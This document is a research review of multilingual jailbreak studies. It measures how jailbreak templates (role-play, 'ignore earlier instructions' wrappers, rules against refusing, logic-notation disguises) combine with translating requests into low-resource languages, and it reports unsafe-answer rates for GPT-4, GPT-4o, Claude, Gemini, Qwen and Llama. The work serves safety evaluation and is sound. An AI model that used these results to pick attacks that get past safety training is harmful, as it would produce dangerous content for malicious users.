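| Llama-3.1-8B, no template | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, template | 0.254 | 0.277 | 0.223 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no template | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, template | 0.039 | 0.158 | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no template | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
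| Qwen2.5-32B, template | 0.171 | 0.434 | 0.325 | 0.309 |

All three models scored higher in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones without the template, but lower with it. None of the scores is close to 1, so a ceiling effect can't explain the reversal. This is the best evidence that a template can break the link between scarce training text and unsafe answers. Atil and colleagues similarly found that one logic-based template succeeded on GPT-4o between 44% and 65% of the time in ten languages, with no clear advantage for the low-resource ones.

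But the results also contradict the broader claim that the language matters little. On Qwen2.5-14B, the template lowered the average score in English and raised it in every other group, so the language determined whether the template helped. On Qwen2.5-32B, scores with the template ranged from 0.196 in Bengali to 0.492 in Vietnamese across the nine languages other than English. A developer who tested the template only in English would have badly underestimated its effect on both Qwen models.

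A malicious instruction might have more influence in the system prompt, since developers often train models to prioritize that text over a user's message. Wei and colleagues tested a malicious system prompt on GPT-4, but only in English. Deng and colleagues joined their template directly to the request, and Orgad and colleagues do not specify where they put theirs. These experiments therefore do not show whether putting the instruction in the system prompt would further shrink the differences between languages.

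Scores can also stay level or fall for reasons other than the template's dominance. The classifier that Orgad and colleagues used gives lower scores to vague or off-topic answers, so a model could comply more often in a low-resource language and still score lower because its answers were worse. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B, whose responses to adversarial prompts scored lower outside English even when it did not refuse.

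## The case that another language can weaken a template

A jailbreak template can fail if the model doesn't understand it. Attacks tend to work less well when the template itself is in another language, or when the model has to answer in one. In some tests, combining a template with another language worked less well than using the same template entirely in English.

### Translating the template

In a follow-up test on ChatGPT, Deng and colleagues translated their role-play template with Google Translate and paired each translation with the requests in the same language. For example, Swahili requests that had been paired with the English template were now paired with a Swahili one.

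| Language of the template | Language of the request | ChatGPT's unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No template | Average of nine languages | 10.19% |
| English | English | 72.06% |
| English | Average of nine languages | 80.92% |
| Same as the request | Average of nine languages | 58.66% |

Translating only the request raised the unsafe rate about nine points above that of the all-English prompt, but translating the template as well lowered it to 13 points below. The translated template was weaker but still accounted for most of the unsafe answers, since the translated requests alone got unsafe answers only about a tenth of the time.

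The rate fell most in the low-resource languages and least in the high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's limited ability in these low-resource languages kept it from fully understanding the template. A role-play template contains many unusual instructions, and a model that misses some of them may never take on the character. That leaves a plain harmful request, which ChatGPT usually refused. The request is much easier to understand because it is short, so a model could read Javanese well enough to recognise the harm but too poorly to follow the template.

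The hypothesis fits the order of the languages, but so does a difference in translation quality. Google Translate is probably worse at Javanese than at Chinese, so it may have damaged the template before ChatGPT received it. Deng and colleagues had found that machine translation made little difference to the requests, but a long template has more places where a bad translation could break it. Testing a version translated by native speakers would have helped separate the two explanations.

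Marx and Dunaiski found some evidence that translation quality matters. An automated attack that spread each request over several messages did worse in Xhosa and Zulu. Its success correlated with the quality of the machine translations at between 0.87 and 0.92 on three standard measures. But the study covers only four languages besides English, so other differences between them could have produced the same pattern. When people ran the attack instead, the rate of harmful responses in Afrikaans rose from 69.35% to 89.39%. The rate also rose from 72.73% to 88.05% in English, which needed no translation, so most of the gain in Afrikaans probably came from having a person run the attack.

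A template might also become less effective in another language because people picked it for its English wording. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an example from a related kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user. An automated search had found English texts that made Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number. Translating them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese lowered the success rate of 74% of them. The strongest texts were especially likely to become less effective, while some of the weak ones improved. These are all widely spoken languages with plenty of training text, so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. The search had kept wordings that happened to work in English, so any change was most likely to weaken the best of them. Deng and colleagues' template was selected in a similar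 way, since it had the most votes on its site. However, selection alone wouldn't explain why the drop on ChatGPT followed the resource level of the languages.

Translating a whole prompt doesn't always weaken it. *IndicSafeEval* machine-translated entire persuasive prompts, including the framing, and tested them on five open models. The prompts succeeded 66.2% of the time in English, 72.3% in Hindi, between 66% and 67% in Bengali and Marathi, and 58.6% in Punjabi, the only language in which they did clearly worse than in English.

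Attacks on two of those models succeeded less often in Punjabi than in Hindi, for different reasons. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, trained mainly on Hindi and English, gave harmful answers to 68.3% of the Hindi prompts and 23.2% of the Punjabi ones, while its refusals rose from 15% to 55%. This is roughly what the comprehension hypothesis predicts, that the persuasion fails to register and the model refuses the request as it ordinarily would. Llama-3.1-8B refused less often in Punjabi (3.4%) than in Hindi (15.3%), but the attack success rate still fell from 71.6% to 65.1% because three times as many of its responses complied only partially.

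### The harmfulness and relevance curses

Llama-3.1-8B's results in Punjabi show that it answers more readily but less well. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) named both tendencies in *The Language Barrier*. Under the *harmfulness curse*, models respond harmfully to malicious requests more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Under the *relevance curse*, they give less relevant responses to such requests in low-resource languages, where they are worse at following instructions.

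Shen and colleagues machine-translated a set of harmful English requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and gave them to GPT-4 without a template. They translated the responses back into English, and GPT-4 then sorted them into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. A harmless response recognised the malicious intent and refused. An irrelevant one was nonsensical or failed to recognise the instruction. The researchers calculated two measures from these labels:

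- Harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)
- Following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all responses)

In the high-resource languages, the harmful rate was at most 2% and the following rate was at least 98%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%.

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant responses, so it overstates how often a request gets a harmful answer. For Igbo, the harmful rate was 38% and the following rate was 72%, so about 27% of all responses were harmful. For Kamba, a language of Kenya, the rates were 28% and 65%, so about 18% of all responses were harmful. The translation model, which handled both the requests and the responses, may also have caused some of the irrelevance.

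The two curses appear at different stages of training. Shen and colleagues compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2, which had only been pre-trained, with the official chat version, which Meta had also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
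|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Official chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The base model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages. Later training reduced harmful responses much more in the high-resource languages, which opened a large gap. The relevance gap already existed, and it grew from 8 points to 54. Shen and colleagues also did their own safety training with data balanced across languages, but the low-resource languages still improved less. They suspect the underlying problem is too little low-resource text in pre-training.

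This suggests why a strong template might gain little from a low-resource language. The harmfulness curse is a difference between languages in how well safety training works, so it should shrink if a template defeats that training in every language. The relevance curse doesn't depend on refusals, so it should remain, and changing the language may mainly make the answers worse.

Both curses are still visible in more recent models. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and six African languages. Without any added attack, average refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Most of the drop in refusals was offset by a rise in what the researchers call deflection, an off-target response that neither refuses nor helps, from 6.1% to 20.1%. The change in harmful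 answers varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate more than doubled, from 13.9% to 32.6%, while Grok-4's fell from 23.1% to 9.0%.

Something similar can happen with agents. Talokar and colleagues suggest that imperfect tool use in other languages explains some cases in which an agent scored well on a harmful task without achieving the task's aim. The agent got partial credit for its tool calls, but their output didn't do what the request asked.

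But better comprehension doesn't always help an attacker. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the African-language requests, deflection generally became rarer, but harmful answers did not consistently become more common. A model that understands a request is better able both to answer it and to see why it should refuse. Failing to understand a template, however, mostly removes a reason to comply. The comprehension hypothesis therefore makes a clearer prediction about translating templates than about translating requests.

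### Requiring the answer in another language

A prompt can also be written in English and request an answer in another language. Without a template, this may make little difference. *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries* (2023) found that the answer's required language had a minimal effect on whether a jailbreak occurred, and that the content of the question mattered most.

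Tejasvi Addagada, an independent researcher, tested the same requirement together with a template in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, released in September 2026. Addagada tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite on 30 requests from HarmBench, a general benchmark of harmful behaviour, and 30 from FinProof, a set about financial crimes such as money laundering and sanctions evasion. The template disguises the harmful request as a data-completion task. The template and the request stayed in English, and only the required language of the answer changed.

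| Model and requests | No template, English | Template, English answer | Template, Spanish answer | Template, Hindi answer | Template, Arabic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, general | 3.4% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Flash, general | 0.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Flash-Lite, financial | 6.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Flash, financial | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

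The percentages are success rates. A response counted as a success only if it was on topic and specific enough to act on, so a vague answer could fail even if the model had not refused. Eleven of the twelve results in other languages are below the English result for the same model and requests. The exception is Arabic on Flash-Lite's financial requests, where one more request succeeded than in English. The largest drop was on Flash's financial requests, where requiring an Arabic answer cut the success rate from 100% to 33.3%.

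Addagada offers two explanations. The first is the relevance curse, in a slightly broader sense than Shen and colleagues' that includes incomplete answers as well as irrelevant ones. On this account, the template has already overcome most refusals, so another language can add little compliance, and the model writes a worse answer in that language. The second explanation applies to Flash on the financial requests. Flash ignored the language requirement and replied in English in 78% to 89% of the responses checked for Spanish and Arabic. Addagada suggests that the requirement acted as an extra trigger for refusal there.

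The second explanation matters because it applies to the most striking number in the table. If most of Flash's replies to the financial requests in the Arabic condition were in English, poor Arabic can account for only a minority of the failures. Another unusual requirement, such as an odd writing style in English, might have made the model just as suspicious, but Addagada did not test one.

Hindi is better evidence for the relevance curse. Across both models and both sets, 90% of the responses checked in the Hindi condition were in Hindi, compared with 73% for Arabic and 67% for Spanish. Success was 16 to 40 points lower in Hindi than in English in all four rows. But the table gives only success rates, not separate counts of refusals and vague answers, so the relevance curse remains an inference.

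Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge, so it may have been biased when grading its own answers and those of a closely related model. Addagada therefore repeated the experiment with 20 requests per condition and had both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model grade the responses. The two judges agreed on 93.1% of 377 responses (Cohen's kappa 0.86), and the drop for other languages appeared again, including the large drop for Arabic. This makes bias towards Gemini an unlikely explanation for the drop. It is weaker evidence that the grades were right, since both judges could have trouble with Hindi or Arabic, and no person checked the responses.

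The samples are small, with 30 requests per condition and one run of each. Only five of the eleven drops are individually statistically significant, and three of those are in the row for Flash's financial requests. Addagada relies on the pattern across all twelve comparisons, where a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.003. That probably overstates the evidence, because the three languages in each row are compared with the same English result, and an unusually successful English run would make all three look worse. On the financial requests, the English success rate was already 96.7% or 100%, so the other languages had almost no room to do better.

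Both models come from one company, and Hindi and Arabic are medium-resource rather than low-resource by the CommonCrawl thresholds that Deng and colleagues use. A more serious limit is that Addagada never translated the request. The harmfulness curse concerns requests written in a low-resource language, so the experiment couldn't really test for it. The experiment is good evidence that requiring an answer in another language can weaken this template, but it doesn't show that translating the request would do the same.

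*IndicSafeEval* changed the language of the answer in the opposite direction. It tested Punjabi prompts about illegal activity and found that adding an instruction to reply in English raised the success rate from 68.89% to 82.22%. The rate rose for all six kinds of persuasion, by 3 to 23 percentage points. This fits the idea that models write weaker harmful answers in languages they know less well. A low success rate in Punjabi therefore doesn't necessarily reflect better safety training.

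The instruction might also have helped in other ways, such as by making the answers easier for the judge to assess. Grading can greatly affect these comparisons. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same translated attacks had a success rate of 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7%, depending on the judge.

### When the template and the task are in different languages

MultiJail's main experiment put an English template around a request in another language. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale, with 12 models, 12 South Asian languages and 45,216 prompts. They call their templates wrappers and divide them into four families: role-play, instructions to ignore earlier ones, demands to translate something and then act on it, and demands for a particular output format.

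The tasks inside these wrappers were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri built them from Wikipedia text and used their harmful requests only in a separate test without wrappers. In the main version of the experiment, each model had to reply in a fixed format stating whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. Choosing to comply with a wrapped task counted as a successful jailbreak. A "jailbreak success rate" of 70% therefore means the model agreed to do a harmless task 70% of the time, and it can't be compared with the unsafe rates in MultiJail.

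The fixed reply format also caused many of the refusals. GPT-4o refused 65% of the harmless tasks even without a wrapper. When the researchers let models answer without the format, nearly every wrapped task counted as a jailbreak, as one would expect when the tasks are harmless.

The results still give some idea of whether a model complies with an English wrapper around a task in another language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested this with two of the four families. Averaged across models, compliance under the format wrappers ranged from 68% in Odia to 77% in Hindi and Urdu. Under the instruction wrappers, it ranged from 46% in Nepali to 61% in Urdu. The format wrappers produced higher compliance on 11 of the 12 models, but the gap varied widely. Grok-4 complied with 70.0% of the tasks under format wrappers and 21.7% under instruction wrappers, while Llama 4 Maverick complied with about 92%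 under both.

This gap is unlikely to come from models misunderstanding the wrapper, since both kinds of wrapper were in English. An ordinary user might demand a certain format, but an instruction to ignore earlier instructions is a well-known sign of an attack, and models may have had more training against it. If so, the gap is due more to the type of template than to the mixture of languages.

The language of the task seems to have mattered less than the model. With the two families combined, average compliance ranged from about 59% in Nepali and Odia to 68% in Hindi and 69% in Urdu. Within every language, some models complied with fewer than 20% of the tasks and others with more than 95%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give no matching results for the same two families with the wrapper and the task in one language, so it is impossible to tell whether mixing the languages weakened or strengthened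 the wrappers.

*IndicJR* provides even less evidence about role-play. Its overall results include the role-play wrappers, but the paper gives no separate figure for them and left them out of the cross-language test. The overall figures also need some caution, because one table gives Llama 3.3 70B a success rate of 97.8% in the version with the fixed reply format, while another lists the model's full result as 45%.

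Changing the script weakened the prompts more than any other change in the study. Many people write South Asian languages in Latin letters online, so Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested prompts in the native script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of the two. Average compliance was 75.5% in the native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in the mixture. Switching from the native script to Latin letters lowered compliance in every language, by between 23 percentage points (Tamil) and 43 (Urdu).

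This fits the comprehension hypothesis, because the words stayed the same and only their spelling became less familiar. But the scoring counted malformed replies as abstentions, so a confused model would have looked more resistant to jailbreaks. Because the tasks were harmless, some of the apparent gain in resistance is also a loss of usefulness for people who write in Latin letters.

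## Whether the gains add up or compound

To tell whether a template and translation reinforce each other, one has to predict how well the combination would work if they didn't. There are several reasonable predictions, and the MultiJail results are higher than some and lower than others.

### Four predictions

Let p0 be the unsafe rate in English without a template, pT the rate in English with the template, pL the rate in another language without the template, and pTL the rate with both. Four simple assumptions each give a prediction for pTL:

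- Additive: pT + pL − p0. Each method adds the same number of percentage points whether or not the other is present. The formula subtracts p0 because pT and pL both include it.
- Independent routes: 1 − (1 − pT)(1 − pL) / (1 − p0). Each method gets past a fixed share of the refusals that the other leaves.
- Multiplied risks: pT × pL / p0. Each method multiplies the unsafe rate by a fixed factor.
- Multiplied odds: the same calculation with odds, p / (1 − p), in place of rates, and the result turned back into a rate.

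The independent-routes formula comes from pharmacology, where it is called Bliss independence. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes it as a model of two drugs that reach the same effect by different routes. Of the four formulas, this one is probably the closest to the idea that templates and translation exploit separate weaknesses. Multiplied odds instead fits the idea that a model has an underlying tendency to comply, which each method raises by a fixed amount.

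The next table applies the formulas to the averages for all nine languages in MultiJail, where the template stayed in English. The predictions are calculated from the rates Deng and colleagues published, and only the last row is their own result.

| Prediction for the combination | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (calculated) | 33.3% | 81.6% |
| Independent routes (calculated) | 31.9% | 74.8% |
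| Multiplied risks (calculated) | 177% | over 1,100% |
| Multiplied odds (calculated) | 72% | 98% |
| Observed | 40.7% | 80.9% |

For GPT-4, the additive prediction is 28.25 + 5.96 − 0.95, or about 33.3%. The observed rate is 7.4 points higher, so the gains compound. ChatGPT's observed rate is 0.7 points below its additive prediction, so its gains are almost exactly additive. Both observed rates are higher than the independent-routes prediction, by about 9 points for GPT-4 and 6 for ChatGPT, and both are well below the rate predicted by multiplying the odds.

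Multiplying the two relative increases gives impossible results because the English rates without a template are so low. On GPT-4, the template made unsafe answers about 30 times as common, and translation made them about six times as common. Applying both factors to the English rate of 0.95% without a template gives a rate above 100%.

Measuring the effect of translation with and without the template shows more clearly how the other three disagree. These figures are also calculated from the published averages.

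| Effect of translating the request | GPT-4, no template | GPT-4, template | ChatGPT, no template | ChatGPT, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 5.0 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Net share of the remaining responses made unsafe | 5% | 17% | 10% | 32% |
| Factor by which the odds rise | 6.6 | 1.7 | 18 | 1.6 |

The two models differ only in the first row. In the second row, translation is more than three times as effective with the template as without it on both models, which looks like reinforcement. In the third row, adding the template reduces translation's effect to a fraction of its original size on both models, which looks like the template dominating. Each view is a correct reading of a single row.

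### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have argued about this for decades, because they often need to know whether two causes of a disease make each other worse. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) cites data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers not exposed to asbestos, and 4.50% for smokers exposed to asbestos. The combination looks much worse than expected if the separate effects are added, which predicts a risk of about 1.5%, but slightly less bad than expected if the relative risks are multiplied, which predicts about 5.8%.

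VanderWeele and Knol also point out that if two exposures both have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both, because effects that add exactly can't also multiply exactly. A claim that translation and templates "interact" therefore means very little unless it specifies the scale.

If a factor raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another, the effects remain opposite whether they are measured in points, ratios or odds. Orgad and colleagues found such a reversal for Qwen2.5-14B, where the template lowered the average score in English and raised it in the other language groups.

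This problem is also unlikely to affect the lower success rates in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*. Addagada counts a combination as compounding if it beats the English template, which is easier than beating the sum of the gains. Most of the combinations did not beat the template. Those combinations would also fall short of all four predictions, unless requiring an answer in another language made the models safer when there was no template, which Addagada did not test.

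### What an additive result can hide

ChatGPT's almost exactly additive result doesn't show that translation and the template worked separately. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, explain why with an example of two people that also applies to two harmful requests. Suppose the first request gets an unsafe answer with the template alone, with translation alone, and with both, while the second gets one only with both. Each method alone then succeeds 50% of the time and the combination succeeds 100% of the time, so the gains add up exactly even though the second request needed both methods.

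The overlap on the first request, where either method would have been enough, hides the reinforcement on the second. If neither method ever makes a request safer, the difference from the additive prediction equals the share of requests that needed both methods minus the share that overlapped. For ChatGPT, the difference is a shortfall of about two requests out of 315. That could mean two requests overlapped and none needed both, or, at the other extreme, that about 30 overlapped and 28 needed both.

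The true numbers are probably towards the upper end. If translation and the template succeeded on unrelated sets of requests, about 22 requests would fall in both sets by chance, and about 19 would have needed both methods. The overlap is likely to be larger, because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the method. *Drug Combinations* gives a version of Bliss's formula that includes this correlation. When the correlation is complete, adding the weaker drug to the stronger one changes nothing. For ChatGPT, the prediction would then be 72.1%, the rate for the template alone, which would leave an even larger excess for reinforcement to explain.

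GPT-4's total rate proves that it gave some unsafe answers that neither method would have got alone. ChatGPT probably did too, but its total rate isn't enough to prove it.

### Ceilings and starting levels

The 100% ceiling constrains ChatGPT much more than GPT-4, because with the English template ChatGPT was only 28 points below it, while GPT-4 was about 72 points below. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was already 28.25% without the template, so the additive prediction for the combination is 99.7%. The observed rate could barely have exceeded that but could easily have fallen short, and at 83.17% it was 16.5 points lower.

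Differences like this happen to cancel out almost exactly in ChatGPT's nine-language average. Results for individual languages range from 8.9 points above the additive prediction in Italian to 16.5 points below it in Bengali. The three languages that fall furthest short (Bengali, Javanese and Thai) are among the four that had the highest rates before the template was added.

This matters most for the low-resource languages.

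| Low-resource languages only | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (calculated) | 37.5% | 86.4% |
| Independent routes (calculated) | 34.9% | 76.1% |
| Multiplied odds (calculated) | 82% | 99% |
| Observed | 44.8% | 79.4% |

GPT-4 is about 7 points above the additive prediction and ChatGPT about 7 points below. Much of this contrast comes from how little room ChatGPT had left to rise, since it is still about 3 points above the independent-routes prediction. The contrast therefore doesn't by itself show that low-resource languages strengthen the template on GPT-4 and weaken it on ChatGPT.

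A high starting rate can also shrink a gain when the rates are far below 100%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares unsafe rates for different kinds of harm with and without jailbreaks. Without them, the rate was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. With them, the rates for all kinds of harm were between about 15% and 23%. The rate for violent crimes rose by at least 13 points, while the rate for sexual content fell to 17.67%.

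Something similar would happen with languages if a template brought them all to about the same unsafe rate. Low-resource languages, which started with the highest rates, would gain the fewest percentage points. Their combined effect with the template would then be smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, even if the language didn't interfere with the template.

### How precise the comparison is

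Each difference from a prediction combines four measured rates, so it is less certain than any one of them. The English rate with the template matters most, and for GPT-4 that rate has a margin of error of about five points. If the true rate were 33% instead of 28%, GPT-4's excess over the additive prediction would drop from 7.4 points to about 2.5.

Every language's comparison also uses that same English rate. On GPT-4, seven of the nine languages beat their additive predictions, but an unusually low English result would have raised all of their margins together, so these aren't seven separate confirmations.

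If every response were independent, the margin of error on GPT-4's excess would be about 5.5 points, and the excess would be statistically significant. But the nine languages share the same 315 requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that treating related questions as independent tends to make error bars too narrow, and recommends a correction based on how closely the scores within each group agree. If MultiJail's nine languages together held no more information than a single language, the margin would widen to about 8 points. But the English and translated conditions also share their requests, so an unusually easy set would raise both, and its effect would partly cancel out. The exact margin depends on the results for individual requests. GPT-4's excess is probably real, but the evidence isn't conclusive, and ChatGPT's 0.7-point shortfall is compatible with a modest excess or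 deficit.

Randomness in the models' answers probably affects the results less than the choice of requests does. Deng and colleagues reran ChatGPT three times without the template, this time letting its responses vary. The average for the nine languages had a standard deviation of only 0.31 points between runs.

The odds calculation has its own weakness. It depends heavily on the English rate without a template, which comes from just three unsafe answers on GPT-4 and two on ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had given six, the multiplied-odds prediction would fall from 72% to 56%. The usual formula for error bars is little help, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the theorem behind it doesn't apply to odds ratios. But the shortfall looks fairly robust. Even if the English rate were about 2.8%, roughly the highest that three answers out of 315 can plausibly support, the prediction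 would be about 47%, still above the 40.7% observed.

### Trying every language in turn

Deng and colleagues also counted how many requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call this kind of measure *union coverage* and argue that researchers should report it alongside the success rate of each version of an attack.

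If a request's outcome in each language were independent of its outcomes in the others, the coverage would be 1 minus the product of the nine failure rates. The middle column gives this value.

| Condition | Average of the nine languages | At least one language, if independent (calculated) | At least one language, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no template | 5.96% | 43% | 27.30% |
| GPT-4, template | 40.71% | 99% | 79.05% |
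| ChatGPT, no template | 10.19% | 63% | 44.76% |
| ChatGPT, template | 80.92% | nearly 100% | 99.37% |

The observed coverage is lower in every row than it would be if outcomes were independent across languages. The gap is clearest for GPT-4 with the template, where 66 of the 315 requests failed in all nine languages, compared with about three expected under independence.

The same requests tend to succeed in language after language because some requests are harder to get answered than others. For example, if one request succeeds 80% of the time in any language and another never succeeds, their average is 40%, close to GPT-4's rate with the template. If each request had a 40% chance, nine independent attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. With these two requests, however, nine attempts would almost certainly get the first answered but never the second, so coverage would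 stay at about 50%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts at the same requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over many requests falls much more slowly, because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same idea for forecasting. From a small number of attempts, they estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, then predict the result of many more attempts. MultiJail's nine attempts are translations rather than repeats, but hard requests limit coverage in the same way.

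Direct evidence also shows that requests differ a great deal in how likely they are to succeed. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model of jailbreak success that accounted for the target model, the strategy and several other factors. The remaining variance was 3.67 between prompts, compared with 0.43 between the study's participants. This means that a prompt one standard deviation above the average has nearly seven times the odds of success of an average prompt.

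In MultiJail, the template seems to have made languages beyond the three low-resource ones more useful on GPT-4. Without the template, the low-resource languages covered 22.86% of the requests, and the other six added only 4.4 points. With it, the low-resource languages covered 68.57%, and the other six added 10.5 points. This fits the finding that GPT-4's results depended less on how much training text a language had when the template was used.

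Average rates can also be a poor guide to coverage. With the template, ChatGPT's average rate was lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, but the three low-resource languages together covered more requests (96.51% against 94.29%). Feng and colleagues report a similar reversal between two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

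Changing the template may spread successes over more requests than changing the language does. Maple and colleagues tested an automated attack in which a second model writes the prompts, using role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. After one round on Mistral-7B, a small open model, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of 100 requests. At least one succeeded on 48%, close to the roughly 49% expected if the outcomes were independent. The comparison with MultiJail is loose because the second model wrote new prompts each time, which would have varied the outcomes even with the same template.

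The coverage figures can't be used directly in the four predictions because the translated conditions had nine attempts at each request and the English ones had one. For GPT-4, using them would make the combination look about 24 points better than additive. A fair test would also give the English prompt nine attempts, perhaps with nine different wordings.

### Which scale suits which question

Percentage points are the natural scale for estimating how much harm a combination might add. For every 1,000 harmful requests, translation adds about 50 unsafe answers on GPT-4 without the template and about 125 with it. On ChatGPT, it adds about 96 without the template and 89 with it. These numbers would help a developer decide where extra safety training would prevent the most unsafe answers. VanderWeele and Knol give the same reason for preferring this scale in public health. In their lung cancer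 example, asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by more than it multiplies a smoker's, but removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

The additive and independent-routes predictions both help judge whether the combination gets answers that neither method gets alone. A rate between the two predictions only suggests that it does. Odds are better for comparing models or languages that start from very different rates, since they can't predict a rate above 100%, but they need a baseline of more than two or three unsafe answers. Ratios of unsafe rates are of little use for MultiJail. For a determined attacker with time to try many versions, union coverage is more relevant than any of these measures.

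VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures, and preferably the underlying rates, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Deng and colleagues report the rates but not the outcome of each request in each condition. With those outcomes, readers could count the requests that got an unsafe answer only from the combination.

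## Why the result changes with the model and the language

In MultiJail, the effects of translation and the template compounded on GPT-4 but not on ChatGPT, and two models from one company are too few to show why. Atil and colleagues tested the combination more widely, with six models, ten languages and two templates. On GPT-4o, one of the templates became far more effective in Bengali than in English and stopped working in Turkish.

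### Six models in ten languages

Atil and colleagues took 200 requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, both public benchmarks. The languages were English, Spanish, German and Chinese (high-resource), Arabic, Turkish and Korean (medium-resource), and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu (low-resource). They tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and four open ones, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They ran each request in every language without a template and with each of the two templates, so they filled all four cells for every model.

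Neither template is role-play. One combines rules against refusing with odd-looking text that an automated search found to make compliance more likely. The researchers used a version optimised for GPT-4o on all six models. The other template rewrites the request in formal logic notation and presents it as an exercise in formal semantics, the study of meaning using logic.

For the logic template, GPT-4o-mini turned each English request into a logical expression. The researchers then translated only the predicate names, which are the ordinary words in the expression. They do not specify whether they translated the rules in the other template, or how they translated the requests. This is a serious gap because Deng and colleagues' template lost much of its effect on ChatGPT when they translated it along with the request.

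GPT-4o judged the responses using MultiJail's three labels (safe, unsafe and invalid). It judged them in the original language because preliminary tests had suggested that translating them into English made the labels less accurate. Native speakers labelled 100 responses in each language except Swahili, for which the team found no annotator. Agreement ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With six models and three kinds of prompt, 100 responses leave only five or six for each combination. The check therefore supports the judge in general but can't confirm a single surprising result, such as GPT-4o's in Bengali.

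### One template, very different outcomes

The table shows four of the HarmBench comparisons for the template with rules against refusing. The last column adds the separate gains together.

| Model and language | Neither | Template only | Language only | Both | Additive (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 4.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 82.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish | 4.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 17% |
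| Claude Sonnet 4, Swahili | 6.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Telugu | 11.5% | 99.0% | 47.5% | 58.0% | 135% |

The first row shows very strong compounding. With the template, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 164 of the 200 requests in Bengali. The template alone succeeded on 30 requests in English and translation alone on 16, so at least 118 requests needed both. The result for Sonnet 4 in Swahili is similar, with at least 83 requests needing both.

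In Turkish, the template did not increase the number of unsafe answers from GPT-4o, which gave 10 with it and 12 without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, switching from English to Telugu while using the template cut the number of unsafe answers from 198 of 200 to 116.

These differences are too consistent for HarmBench's choice of requests to explain them. On AdvBench, the same template succeeded on GPT-4o 11.0% of the time in English, 92.5% in Bengali and 2.9% in Turkish. Its success rate on Sonnet 4 rose from 0.2% in English to 51.4% in Swahili, while on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 99.2% in English to 67.3% in Telugu.

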